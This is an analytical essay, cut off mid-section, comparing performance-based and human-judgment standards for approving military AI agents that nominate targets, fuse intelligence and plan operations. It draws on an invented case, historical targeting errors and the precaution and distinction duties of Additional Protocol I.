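# Measured Reliability or Required Human Judgment: Two Standards for Military AI Agents

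## Two ways to decide whether a military AI agent may be used

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, merge intelligence from many sources and draft plans of operations. The best-known dispute about such uses concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Software that fires nothing raises much the same question of when an army may rely on it, since its output can determine who is attacked. One answer depends on how often the system errs and whom it harms. Another requires a person to exercise judgment however well the machine performs. The two answers rarely conflict while people outperform machines, but they do conflict once a machine makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace.

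### Agents and their military tasks

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. It answers a question and then stops. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a goal, plans steps towards it, uses tools such as databases or sensor feeds, examines the results, and repeats the cycle until it counts the goal as reached. The agent also keeps a memory of earlier steps. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who tells an agent in plain language that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent might find that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and return a probable answer with its reasons. Earlier systems could pursue only goals that their builders had anticipated.

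Such agents could take on three tasks that affect who gets killed. Target nomination means proposing a person or object to attack, before any decision to attack is made. Intelligence fusion means combining drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture. For example, an agent must work out whether a radar return at 45 miles per hour and a camera track at 38 come from the same vehicle. Planning means turning a commander's aim into ordered steps. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set sub-goals for surveillance and interception, then reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar.

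Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armies have got with this. The defence company Anduril sells a platform, Lattice, that merges feeds from thousands of sensors, but no public evidence shows a language-model agent at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer described a network of agents for commanders that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

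### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, the rules for the conduct of war, imposes several duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. It also protects fighters who have surrendered. The duty to take precautions requires all feasible steps to verify targets and limit harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, distinction permits an attack on an army truck full of ammunition, but proportionality may still forbid it if the truck is in a crowded market. A system can therefore identify every truck correctly and still propose unlawful attacks.

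### One invented case under three standards

Suppose an agent watches the roads of a contested town and nominates vehicles for attack. An independent record later shows that 2 in every 100 vehicles it nominated were civilian. This is the agent's share of wrong nominations. The staff who would otherwise do the job get 4 in 100 nominations wrong under the same conditions, which is the human baseline. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, which is the fraction of all observed civilian vehicles that were nominated.

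An outcome-based standard permits or forbids a system according to its measured errors and effects. Whether it favours the agent depends on how well the rule requires a system to perform. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, identified three possible thresholds for a narrower problem, whether a robot can recognise surrender. If the threshold is what soldiers actually achieve, the agent passes, with 2 errors in 100 against the staff's 4. If it is what soldiers would achieve by making every reasonable effort, the result depends on the error rate of careful officers, which has not been given. The staff may be careless, and if careful officers would get only 1 in 100 wrong, the agent fails. If the threshold is near perfection, the agent also fails. Sparrow thinks that people who justify the laws of war by their consequences should accept the actual human record, while those who ground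 them in duties to the individual should ask for at least reasonable care.

It also matters whether a rule limits the error rate or the total number of errors. Staff who nominate 50 vehicles a week, 4% of them civilian, put about 2 civilian vehicles on the list. An agent that nominates 500, 2% of them civilian, puts about 10 there. A rule about errors per nomination would allow the agent, but a rule about the number of civilians endangered may not. An error rate measured in one setting also may not hold in another. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the place and the user, and gives the example of a rifle that works perfectly in a laboratory but jams in a sandy desert. The article recommends comparing people working with the system against people working without it, which is harder than measuring the agent's performance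 alone.

A procedural requirement is a rule that a person must exercise judgment at a stated point, whatever the system's measured performance. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, framed the problem this way in joint work with the International Committee of the Red Cross, when it looked for ways to keep humans in decisions to use force "regardless of the sophistication of the technology". Such a rule prohibits an agent that sends its nominations straight to an armed drone, whether it gets 2 in 100 wrong or 2 in 100,000, but allows the staff to continue even though they get 4 in 100 wrong.

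The rule also has to define "judgment". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on. Nobody would call that meaningful control, even though a human fires the weapon. The paper contrasts this person with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but uses their information, along with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, to judge whether the shot is lawful. An officer who clicks "approve" on each vehicle could resemble either the person pressing the button or the pilot.

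A hybrid standard demands both tested performance and human judgment. Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control is hybrid in effect, because it includes both informed, conscious decisions by operators and a weapon designed and tested for effective control. The US directive on autonomous weapons also combines the two, referring to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requiring realistic testing. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported in June that the president had ordered an update to the directive. In the town, a hybrid rule that sets the human baseline as the minimum performance would admit the agent only if an officer also weighs its nominations. It would reject a worse agent that leaves 6 in 100 nominations wrong even after an officer has weighed each one, though a purely procedural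 rule would allow it.

### What "a human must decide" can mean

People who say that a human must decide may be making any of three claims. The error claim is that having a human decide reduces mistakes. The legal claim is that the law requires a human to decide. The moral claim is that human judgment matters even if it doesn't reduce mistakes.

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, assign three functions to the person who controls a weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or causing excessive damage. As an "accountability attractor", the person secures the conditions under which a court could convict someone for an unlawful attack. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve all three functions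 every time, but each function rests on its own premises, so an argument for one can succeed even when an argument for another fails.

The fail-safe function depends on the error claim, which Amoroso and Tamburrini support by pointing out that machines and people err in different ways. Researchers who set out to fool image-recognition systems made them mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which hardly any human would do. So a system that beats people on average may still fail where a person would have seen the problem at once. If the agent nominated the 2 civilian vehicles in the town because of errors like these, a reviewing officer might catch both. But hurried officers may approve nearly everything, which would leave the share of civilian vehicles at 2 in 100. Confident officers may replace good nominations with worse ones of their own and raise the share towards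 4 in 100.

Only a comparison with real reviewers can settle this. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons, whether they argue from consequences or from principle, assume a soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The staff in the example, with their rate of 4 in 100, already fall short of that ideal. And if a later agent does better alone than with a reviewer, the error claim becomes a reason to remove the reviewer.

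Supporters of the legal claim must argue from treaties, custom and their interpretation, because error rates cannot establish it. Horowitz and Scharre found these supporters divided about what they were claiming. Some see human control as a way to make sure that a weapon complies with existing law, so a weapon that complies without it breaks no further rule. Others hold that control is a separate requirement that even an otherwise lawful weapon must meet, and some of them add that the law has always contained it implicitly, because until now nobody could use force without a human. The draft text under negotiation in Geneva, which calls for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, is closer to the first view. Anyone who thinks the law does not yet require a human but ought to is proposing new law, and must justify it with the error claim or the moral claim.

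The moral claim applies regardless of the agent's error rate of 2 in 100. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that respect for human dignity, including that of enemy combatants, requires life-and-death decisions to be traceable to human intentions. On that view, the 98 correct nominations raise the same problem as the 2 wrong ones, so halving the error rate again would not solve it. Someone who rejects the claim has to contest this idea of dignity or explain why a commander's decision to deploy the agent is enough human intention.

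The accountability function fits none of the three claims neatly. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that, because criminal law requires intent or knowledge, a commander could plead ignorance of an agent's bizarre mistake while its programmers could plead that they never chose the target. That is a premise about law, but the further idea that somebody ought to answer for the two civilian vehicles, even if human staff would have hit four, is a moral one. A reviewer who signs every nomination without the means to check it could be named as responsible but would hardly deserve the blame.

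### Where a person can stand

Debates about human control often refer to "the loop", which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains as a general stand-in for a decision-making process. A person *in* the loop approves each attack. A person *on* the loop supervises while the system attacks, and can stop it. A commander can also set limits beforehand and then let the system run. In the town, the commander might allow attacks only on military trucks, on the northern road, between two and four in the morning. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of the finer differences between human roles. For example, approval may mean choosing from a list of possible targets or merely confirming the only one offered.

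Requiring a person to approve each attack gives that person the most control but slows the system the most. Sparrow notes that this approach fails where the enemy jams communications, or where the fighting moves faster than anyone can decide well. The requirement also has to cover every attack, because if approval is needed only when the system's confidence is low, no one will review the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

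Human supervision has a long record in defence against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with systems that shoot these down automatically while a crew watches, ready to switch the system off. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision only for defences of this kind, aimed at objects. They expect that as weapons get faster, supervisors will be able only to watch. They add that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, gets worse when the human's only power is to override. American doctrine is nevertheless moving towards supervision. The targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisage, according to NDTV, a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

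Opinion is most divided over limits set beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) recommends thinking of the human's role as command, like an officer delegating to subordinates, because close control defeats the purpose of an autonomous system. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* suggests that it might be permissible for a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench if the area and time are narrow enough, since artillery crews don't make a new judgment between shells either. That example differs greatly from a town with mixed traffic. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider limits set beforehand insufficient unless they are so tight that each targeting decision still traces back to a person.

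Where the person belongs depends on why human judgment is required. If the aim is fewer errors, the person belongs wherever checking catches most of them, which may be in testing, months before any attack. The moral claim favours placing the person at the decision to kill. Davidovic attributes much of the disagreement about where humans belong to such differences in purpose. Intelligence fusion and planning complicate the question, because the officer who approves the strike sees a picture that an agent has already assembled. Davidovic argues that this leaves the approval with little substance.

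## The argument that results should decide

Supporters of an outcome-based standard usually argue by comparison. Soldiers and their staffs already kill people they should not, so a machine that did this less often would be an improvement, whoever or whatever made the decision. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rules of war exist to limit unlawful harm.
2. Tests or experience can show that a system causes less of it than the people who would otherwise do the job.
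3. No other consideration outweighs that difference.
4. So armed forces may use the system or, in a stronger version, must use it.

Most of the people and governments who argue this way defend only part of it.

### Who defends which premise

The first premise appears in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper describes protecting civilians from unnecessary suffering as "one of the main purposes" of the law of war, which implies that there are others. The law also protects combatants, whom the enemy may lawfully kill, by banning weapons that aggravate their suffering to no military purpose. The paper adds that civilian deaths do not necessarily mean that anyone broke the law. Reductions in civilian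 harm and in unlawful harm must therefore be measured separately. A smaller warhead would spare bystanders near a lawful target but would not stop an army from mistaking a family's car for a military vehicle.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known defender of the second premise. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* presents his hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers do, and argues that even an imperfect robot that did so would reduce civilian casualties. One of his reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013), a lawyer's reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, suggests that such a system might also carry better sensors, or non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack. These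 were predictions, since no fully autonomous weapon had yet got past the design stage. Schmitt thought a ban premature for that reason, but it also meant that nobody could have shown that such a weapon outperformed people. He also doubted that machines would soon be able to judge the military advantage of a strike. He proposed that people set cautious limits on civilian harm in advance, which would still rely on human judgment.

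The United States' 2018 paper states that "smart" weapons have been shown to reduce risks to civilians, and cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years with hundreds of bombs before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. But a person had chosen that bridge as the target. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) separates three uses of autonomy: hitting a target that the operator has picked, helping the operator decide what to attack, and selecting targets that the operator did not know about. An agent that nominates vehicles falls under the second, and an agent connected directly to an armed drone falls under the third. Guided bombs are evidence about the first, and their accuracy does little to show whether software can tell an army truck from a civilian one.

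Russia made a similar claim in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the convention's review conference. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said without giving figures that autonomous weapons had big advantages in helping to comply with the law, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

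Neither government clearly endorses the third premise. Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance, but it wants each state to choose the form. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the key issue as making machines carry out commanders' intentions, partly by enabling appropriate human judgment. Both governments present human control as a means to lawful attacks. Taken strictly, this position would allow them to drop human control once a machine did better alone, but neither drew that conclusion.

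Philosophers and lawyers address the third premise more directly. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues against a ban but does not claim that using the weapons is right all things considered. Sparrow rejects the premise in *Robots and Respect*. He thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but concludes that the remaining moral objection can support a prohibition. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban, acknowledge in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) that it is hard to argue with someone who thinks removing the human is wrong in itself, because people either accept that principle or do not.

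### The human record

Much of the argument's appeal comes from how badly people behave and perform in war. On behaviour, supporters most often cite a US Army mental-health survey from Iraq. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, and was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reported that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10% said that they had mistreated non-combatants or needlessly damaged property. 17% thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had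 injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

These answers are alarming, but they don't provide a human baseline. The survey measured attitudes and the misconduct respondents admitted to. Someone who kicks in a door without reason counts in the same 10% as someone who beats a prisoner. The survey did not measure how many attacks hit the wrong people, and it did not include the staff officers who nominate targets, who may be better or worse than troops on patrol.

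Supporters also cite disasters in which people misidentified their targets. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing that it was descending to attack. Schmitt points out that the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The official investigation suggested that stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. In 1994 the pilots of two American fighters over northern Iraq flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters for a close look, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a team that had followed an aid worker's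 car for hours misread his errands as preparations for a bombing.

Such cases show that a human decision is not guaranteed to be correct. They are weaker evidence for the second premise, because an error rate cannot be calculated without the number of correct decisions. Machines also make errors. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Scharre (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and that a system for recognising friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in many exercises, failed to correct the mistake.

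The type of error also matters. The *Vincennes* crew misread an instrument, which software would be unlikely to do. In Kabul the cameras worked, but the team misinterpreted the footage. A language-model agent given the same footage and the same suspicion might have made the same mistake. An agent that fuses intelligence has to interpret it better than people do, and the *Vincennes* case is no evidence that one can.

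### Which people the machine has to beat

In the invented town from the previous section, the agent makes 2 wrong nominations in 100, fewer than the ordinary staff's 4 but more than the 1 assumed for careful officers.

Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they are, which is the right comparison if the army's only alternative is its existing staff. Comparing robots with the best officers makes sense only if there are enough of those officers. If the town requires 50 nominations a week and the careful officers have time for 10, ordinary staff doing all 50 would make 2 errors a week on average, and the agent would make 1. Careful officers on 10 cases and the agent on the other 40 would together make 0.9. The officers' better record is therefore a reason to give them the cases where a mistake would do most harm, but it does not justify leaving the other 40 with ordinary staff.

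However, ordinary staff can also improve. According to a report quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, the 2006 survey linked repeated and extended tours to anger and a greater likelihood of lashing out at civilians. The survey team recommended better ethics training. If rest and training could reduce the staff's errors to 1 in 100, the army would have a less harmful option than the agent. Comparing the agent with exhausted staff would then overstate the agent's benefits.

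The most demanding baseline is staff who already have the machine's help. Scharre uses a version of it when he compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. If an officer reviewing the agent's nominations catches half of the wrong ones and so cuts the error rate from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, removing the officer doubles the errors. Separate evidence is needed to show whether real reviewers catch that many, since the *Vincennes* crew misidentified an airliner even with a machine's help.

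Schmitt's reading of the duty to take precautions supports this baseline. He thinks an attacker may not use an autonomous system alone if another feasible means of identification would measurably improve the result. His example is a drone that first narrows down where the enemy is, but an officer with time to check seems to qualify too.

The baseline should be the least harmful arrangement that the army could actually adopt. Anyone who thinks that only results matter has no reason to ignore a better option, even if it includes a person. The baseline might be unaided staff in an attack that leaves no time for review, but almost certainly not in a campaign planned over weeks.

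### When the machine attacks more often

As the town example showed, a machine with a lower error rate can still harm more people if it acts more often. Suppose 4 of the staff's 100 attacks are wrongful, compared with 20 of the agent's 1,000. People who care about results should care about the number of wrongful attacks, because that is what the town experiences.

Supporters can reply that harm should be counted per military objective achieved. Suppose the staff need 100 attacks to stop supplies on one road, and 4 of those attacks are wrongful. If the agent's 1,000 attacks close ten similar roads, it averages 2 wrongful attacks per road, half as many as the staff. A more accurate system might even need fewer attacks, as the 2018 American paper says of guided weapons, which need fewer shots for the same advantage. If the agent could close the road with 60 attacks, it would make 1.2 wrongful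 ones on average.

The reply therefore depends on how many attacks each objective takes. With half the staff's error rate, the agent causes less harm per road than the staff do only if it needs fewer than 200 attacks to close one.

I think this reply succeeds against the bare figure of 20, but it assumes that the additional objectives are worth as much as the first. When attacks become cheap, armies may start to attack things they would once have left alone. If the first 100 of the 1,000 attacks close the only important road and the other 900 destroy trucks of little value, those 900 add 18 wrongful attacks for almost no military gain. An average over all 1,000 would hide this, especially if the army decides for itself what counts as an objective. A fair comparison has to include what each further batch of attacks achieves.

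Easier attacks may also affect whether a war happens. According to Ethik und Militär (2014), Arkin himself lists mission creep and a lower threshold for entering war among the ethical objections. A machine could cause less harm than people in every attack and for every objective, and still increase total harm by making wars easier to start or extend, which no test of the machine would detect.

### One flaw in every copy

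An error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen separately or all at once. Different people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but copies of a program share the same flaws. Scharre argues that a fleet of autonomous weapons could therefore fail catastrophically even if each weapon failed less often than one under human control.

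Suppose copies of one agent make 1,000 nominations a day across a whole front. If their errors are independent, an error rate of 2 in 100 means about 20 wrong nominations a day and hardly ever more than 35. But the same average could come from 49 days without errors and one day on which all 1,000 nominations are wrong. Staff who average 40 independent errors a day have a higher error rate than either version of the agent, but they would almost never make more than 60 in one day. Real systems will fall between these extremes. A milder case of simultaneous failure occurred when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific and all their onboard computers shut down. Testing had missed the problem.

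A shared flaw does more harm the longer it runs before someone stops it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. One flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The other circles for over two and a half hours looking for one. If both had the same faulty software, the second would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target. Nomination software has no fuel limit, so the harm it does depends on how many of its proposals people act on before anybody notices a pattern of errors.

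Supporters reply that people's errors are not fully independent either. Just under 10% of the troops in the 2006 survey said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and a bad order or a false report can mislead a whole headquarters. Supporters also argue that software can be corrected centrally. The 2019 American paper mentions updates as a way to improve a weapon's ability to avoid civilian casualties, and one update could fix every copy, whereas retraining an army takes years. Both replies are sound, but an update helps only after someone has found the flaw. An outcome-based standard can account for this by setting limits for the worst plausible day as well as the average, although Scharre warns that nobody can reliably predict how often rare failures of complex systems will occur.

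Enemies make that harder still because they look for flaws on purpose. They may hack a system, feed it false data, or learn its habits and exploit them, so an error rate measured before the enemy has studied the system may not last. Schmitt replies that fighters have posed as civilians to deceive human-operated weapons for decades, and nobody concluded that those weapons were unlawful. He adds that treating successful deception as grounds for a ban would encourage more of it. That is a good argument against a ban, but it does not show that the machine keeps its advantage over people. Once a disguise deceives an agent, the enemy can reuse it against every copy until someone corrects the flaw, whereas a second pilot might not be deceived.

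### May use and must use

Under the permissive version of the conclusion, armed forces may use a system that causes less unlawful harm. Its defenders only have to show that no other consideration forbids the system. A state could accept this version and still keep people in charge out of respect for human dignity or caution about untested software. Such a state would disagree only with those who want to require every other state to do the same.

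The obligatory version of the argument is that armed forces must use the system. Arkin comes close to this position when he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and writes that technology "can, must, and should" be used to protect non-combatants better. He does not describe himself as a supporter of autonomous weapons, and he hopes that nobody will ever need them. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) makes a weaker claim, that taking the opportunities the technology offers can be as important as minimising its risks.

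Schmitt supplies a legal basis for the obligation, although he uses it mainly to restrict autonomous weapons. Attackers must choose the means likely to cause the least civilian harm, provided that this does not sacrifice military advantage. He infers that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. By the same rule, an army should have to choose the autonomous weapon if it would do less harm without sacrificing military advantage. The United States comes close to this conclusion in its 2019 paper, suggesting that using a more discriminating autonomous system in place of a minefield or artillery "might even be regarded as an additional precaution that should be taken".

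This duty covers only feasible choices, and an army may have only a few of the better systems and need them elsewhere. On Schmitt's account, it also applies only to weapons the attacker has. If the attacker has no autonomous weapon, a human-controlled attack that meets the other rules remains lawful even if it kills more civilians than an autonomous one would have. So a state could avoid the duty by never buying autonomous weapons, which is why Schmitt thinks a ban could leave civilians in greater danger.

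The obligatory version also conflicts much more sharply with a procedural requirement. Suppose that in the town the agent alone gets 2 in 100 nominations wrong, and that officers who review its list raise the error rate to 3 in 100 by replacing good nominations with bad ones. The permissive version would let the army keep the officers. The obligatory version would require the army to remove them if it could do so without losing military advantage, while a rule that a person must decide would require the army to keep them.

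## Whether the law of war demands careful conduct or a correct result

Existing law would settle that conflict if it already required the officers to stay or the army to follow the lower error rate. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats its rules on precautions in attack as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty. The Protocol does not mention error rates or explicitly require a human to approve each attack, so the answer has to be inferred from the kind of duties it creates and who holds them.

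### Effort and outcome

A state must keep its own police out of a foreign embassy. This is an obligation of result, which means the outcome decides whether the state has breached it. If officers force their way in, the state is in breach however well it trained them. The state must also take appropriate steps to protect the embassy from a mob. This is an obligation of conduct, so the state has complied if it posts enough guards, even if the crowd gets in.

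The International Court of Justice applied this idea in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. The Court held that a state need not succeed in preventing genocide but must use all means reasonably available. It added that a state breaches the duty only if a genocide actually takes place. Longobardo, in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*, finds this inconsistent. If the duty concerns effort, a state that does nothing has already breached it, and the genocide merely explains why another state would go to court. The same disagreement arises over whether a careless attack breaches the law if it happens to harm no civilian.

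Roberto Ago, who led the UN's early work on state responsibility, used "obligation of conduct" only for a duty to do one specified thing. A rule that an officer must approve every strike would fit his definition. Courts now use the term for duties of best effort, which leave the method open. An army could in principle meet such a duty with careful testing and good software, so the law of war could regulate conduct without requiring a human to act at any particular moment.

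### The duties in Additional Protocol I

In *The Relevance of the Concept of Due Diligence for International Humanitarian Law*, Longobardo (2019) argues that some rules of the law of war require due diligence, the standard of effort underlying modern obligations of conduct. The Protocol does not label its duties this way, so their classification depends on their wording.

Articles 48 and 51(2) look most like obligations of result, because neither mentions effort or feasibility. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants "at all times" and direct operations "only against military objectives". Under Article 51(2), civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reports that scholars disagree about whether a mistaken attack on civilians breaches these rules. Some argue that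 it does, since the Protocol requires wilfulness for the corresponding war crime but does not mention it in these articles. Others reply that an attacker cannot "direct" an attack at civilians, or make them its "object", while honestly and reasonably believing them to be fighters.

Pacholska thinks the second view has more support, though that support is modest. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. She rejects a common argument for this view, that states pay compensation for honest mistakes without admitting liability. States pay for obvious violations on the same terms, so the payments don't show that honest mistakes are lawful.

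If the strict view is right, every attack on a civilian vehicle in the invented town is a breach, whoever nominated it. That would mean 2 breaches per 100 attacks with the agent and 4 with the staff. The strict view is therefore no reason to prefer people who make more mistakes, even though it seems the harshest on machines.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", attacks with weapons that "cannot be directed" at one, and attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The rule bans a way of attacking, so someone who fires unguided rockets into a town at random breaches it at launch, even if every rocket lands in an empty field. The classification depends on whether an attack is "of a nature to strike" military and civilian targets without distinction, which describes what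 the attack is liable to do. Test results are good evidence of that, so measured performance matters even though the rule does not prescribe an outcome.

How much performance the law requires is less clear. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, plus three to five civilians whose brooms or telephones it misidentified as guns. Critics object that the drone targets those civilians, whereas the bomb only kills them incidentally. Wood answers that a drone makes no choices. On this view, the commander directs either weapon at the command centre, and the Protocol obliges him to choose the one expected to kill fewer civilians.

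The answer is persuasive for a building that is a lawful target. It is weaker for the town, where civilian cars and army trucks share a road and each vehicle is a separate object of attack. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for targets along that road cannot say he aimed at a lawful target that happened to contain civilians.

Article 57 is mostly about effort. Paragraph 1 requires that "constant care shall be taken to spare" civilians in military operations, and the word "care" makes this an obligation of conduct. It is also the broadest of these duties. The official commentary of 1987 defines military operations as all movements and activities of the armed forces "with a view to combat". The duty would therefore cover an agent that merges intelligence or sequences the steps of a plan, even if it never nominates a target. Jensen quotes a group of legal experts on cyber warfare who inferred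 from "constant" that nobody involved in an operation may ever ignore its effects on civilians.

Paragraph 2(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilian. The word "feasible" makes this an obligation of conduct too, and what it requires varies with circumstances. Wood gives a parallel from the rule that protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear who is wounded, while the pilot of a fast aircraft strafing the same trench cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. Better tools can also raise the standard. If an agent can compare three camera feeds in seconds, an officer who has it but ignores it may no longer be doing everything feasible.

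Under point (iii), the same people must refrain from launching an attack that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm. This duty depends on the harm expected beforehand, so an attack expected to kill too many civilians breaches it even if the street turns out to be empty. An attack does not breach it merely by killing far more civilians than anyone could have foreseen.

Paragraph 2(b) mixes a duty of conduct with a duty of result. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Once this is apparent, best efforts are no longer enough and the attacker must stop, so far as that is still possible; a shell in flight, for example, cannot be recalled. The paragraph does not specify to whom the fact must become apparent. Jensen concludes that an autonomous weapon must be able to call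 off an attack based on its own data as well as outside information. Read alone, the paragraph would let an army escape the duty to stop by not looking, because nothing would ever become apparent to it. The duty of constant care prevents this by requiring the army to keep watching.

### What a reasonable commander would have known

Courts and lawyers judge compliance with most of these duties by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in 1944. He ordered his men to destroy housing across the region because he believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, but they were not pursuing him in strength. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had been unnecessary. It convicted him on other charges but acquitted him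 on this one because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary on the information he had.

Lawyers derive from this the Rendulic rule, which Wood summarises as judging people by their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule protects a commander from being judged in hindsight, but not if he failed to look for information he could easily have obtained, because that information was also available to him. For a commander who relies on an agent, that should include the agent's test results. If tests had shown that the agent mistakes delivery vans for army trucks at dusk, a commander who used it at dusk without asking about the results could not use surprise as a defence. Whether such knowledge could amount to criminal intent is a separate question. Pacholska also notes that the rule comes from a criminal trial and may not apply in the same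 way when the question is whether a state broke the law.

Pacholska tests the rules on an invented case. A system guarding a military base at night flags a group of people approaching with weapons. They are villagers fleeing an attack who carry machetes for protection, and they ignore the lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they report that the group looks hostile, and he authorises fire. Pacholska concludes that if he could not feasibly have done more, it is defensible to say he broke no rule, although civilians died. In her view, it makes no legal difference whether the false information came from the software or the sentries.

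In the other version, the system fires without any separate check, and Pacholska finds a breach of both precautions and distinction. The same civilians die, but this time the sentries were available and nobody asked them. This supports human review wherever it would add something. It does not show that review is necessary where it would add nothing, and in her own example the sentries got it wrong.

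A careless attack can also hit the right target. Suppose an officer in the town has drone footage of a truck and time to watch it, but orders the strike without looking. The truck turns out to be full of ammunition and nobody else is hurt. The strike has hit a military objective, as Article 48 requires, but the officer has not done everything feasible to verify the target. If the International Court's approach to genocide applied here, the lack of civilian victims might mean there was no breach. Longobardo's reasoning leads to the opposite answer, which also fits the text better, since Article 57 requires verification and not merely the prevention of harm. Hardly anyone would bring such a case, because there would be no victim to complain.

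### Results as evidence of care

Most of these duties concern conduct, but tribunals often have to infer the conduct from its results. In June 1998, early in the border war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean jets dropped cluster bombs on a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. Ethiopia took the matter to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal the two states set up after the war. Eritrea maintained that its target had been the airport and that it had fully complied with international law.

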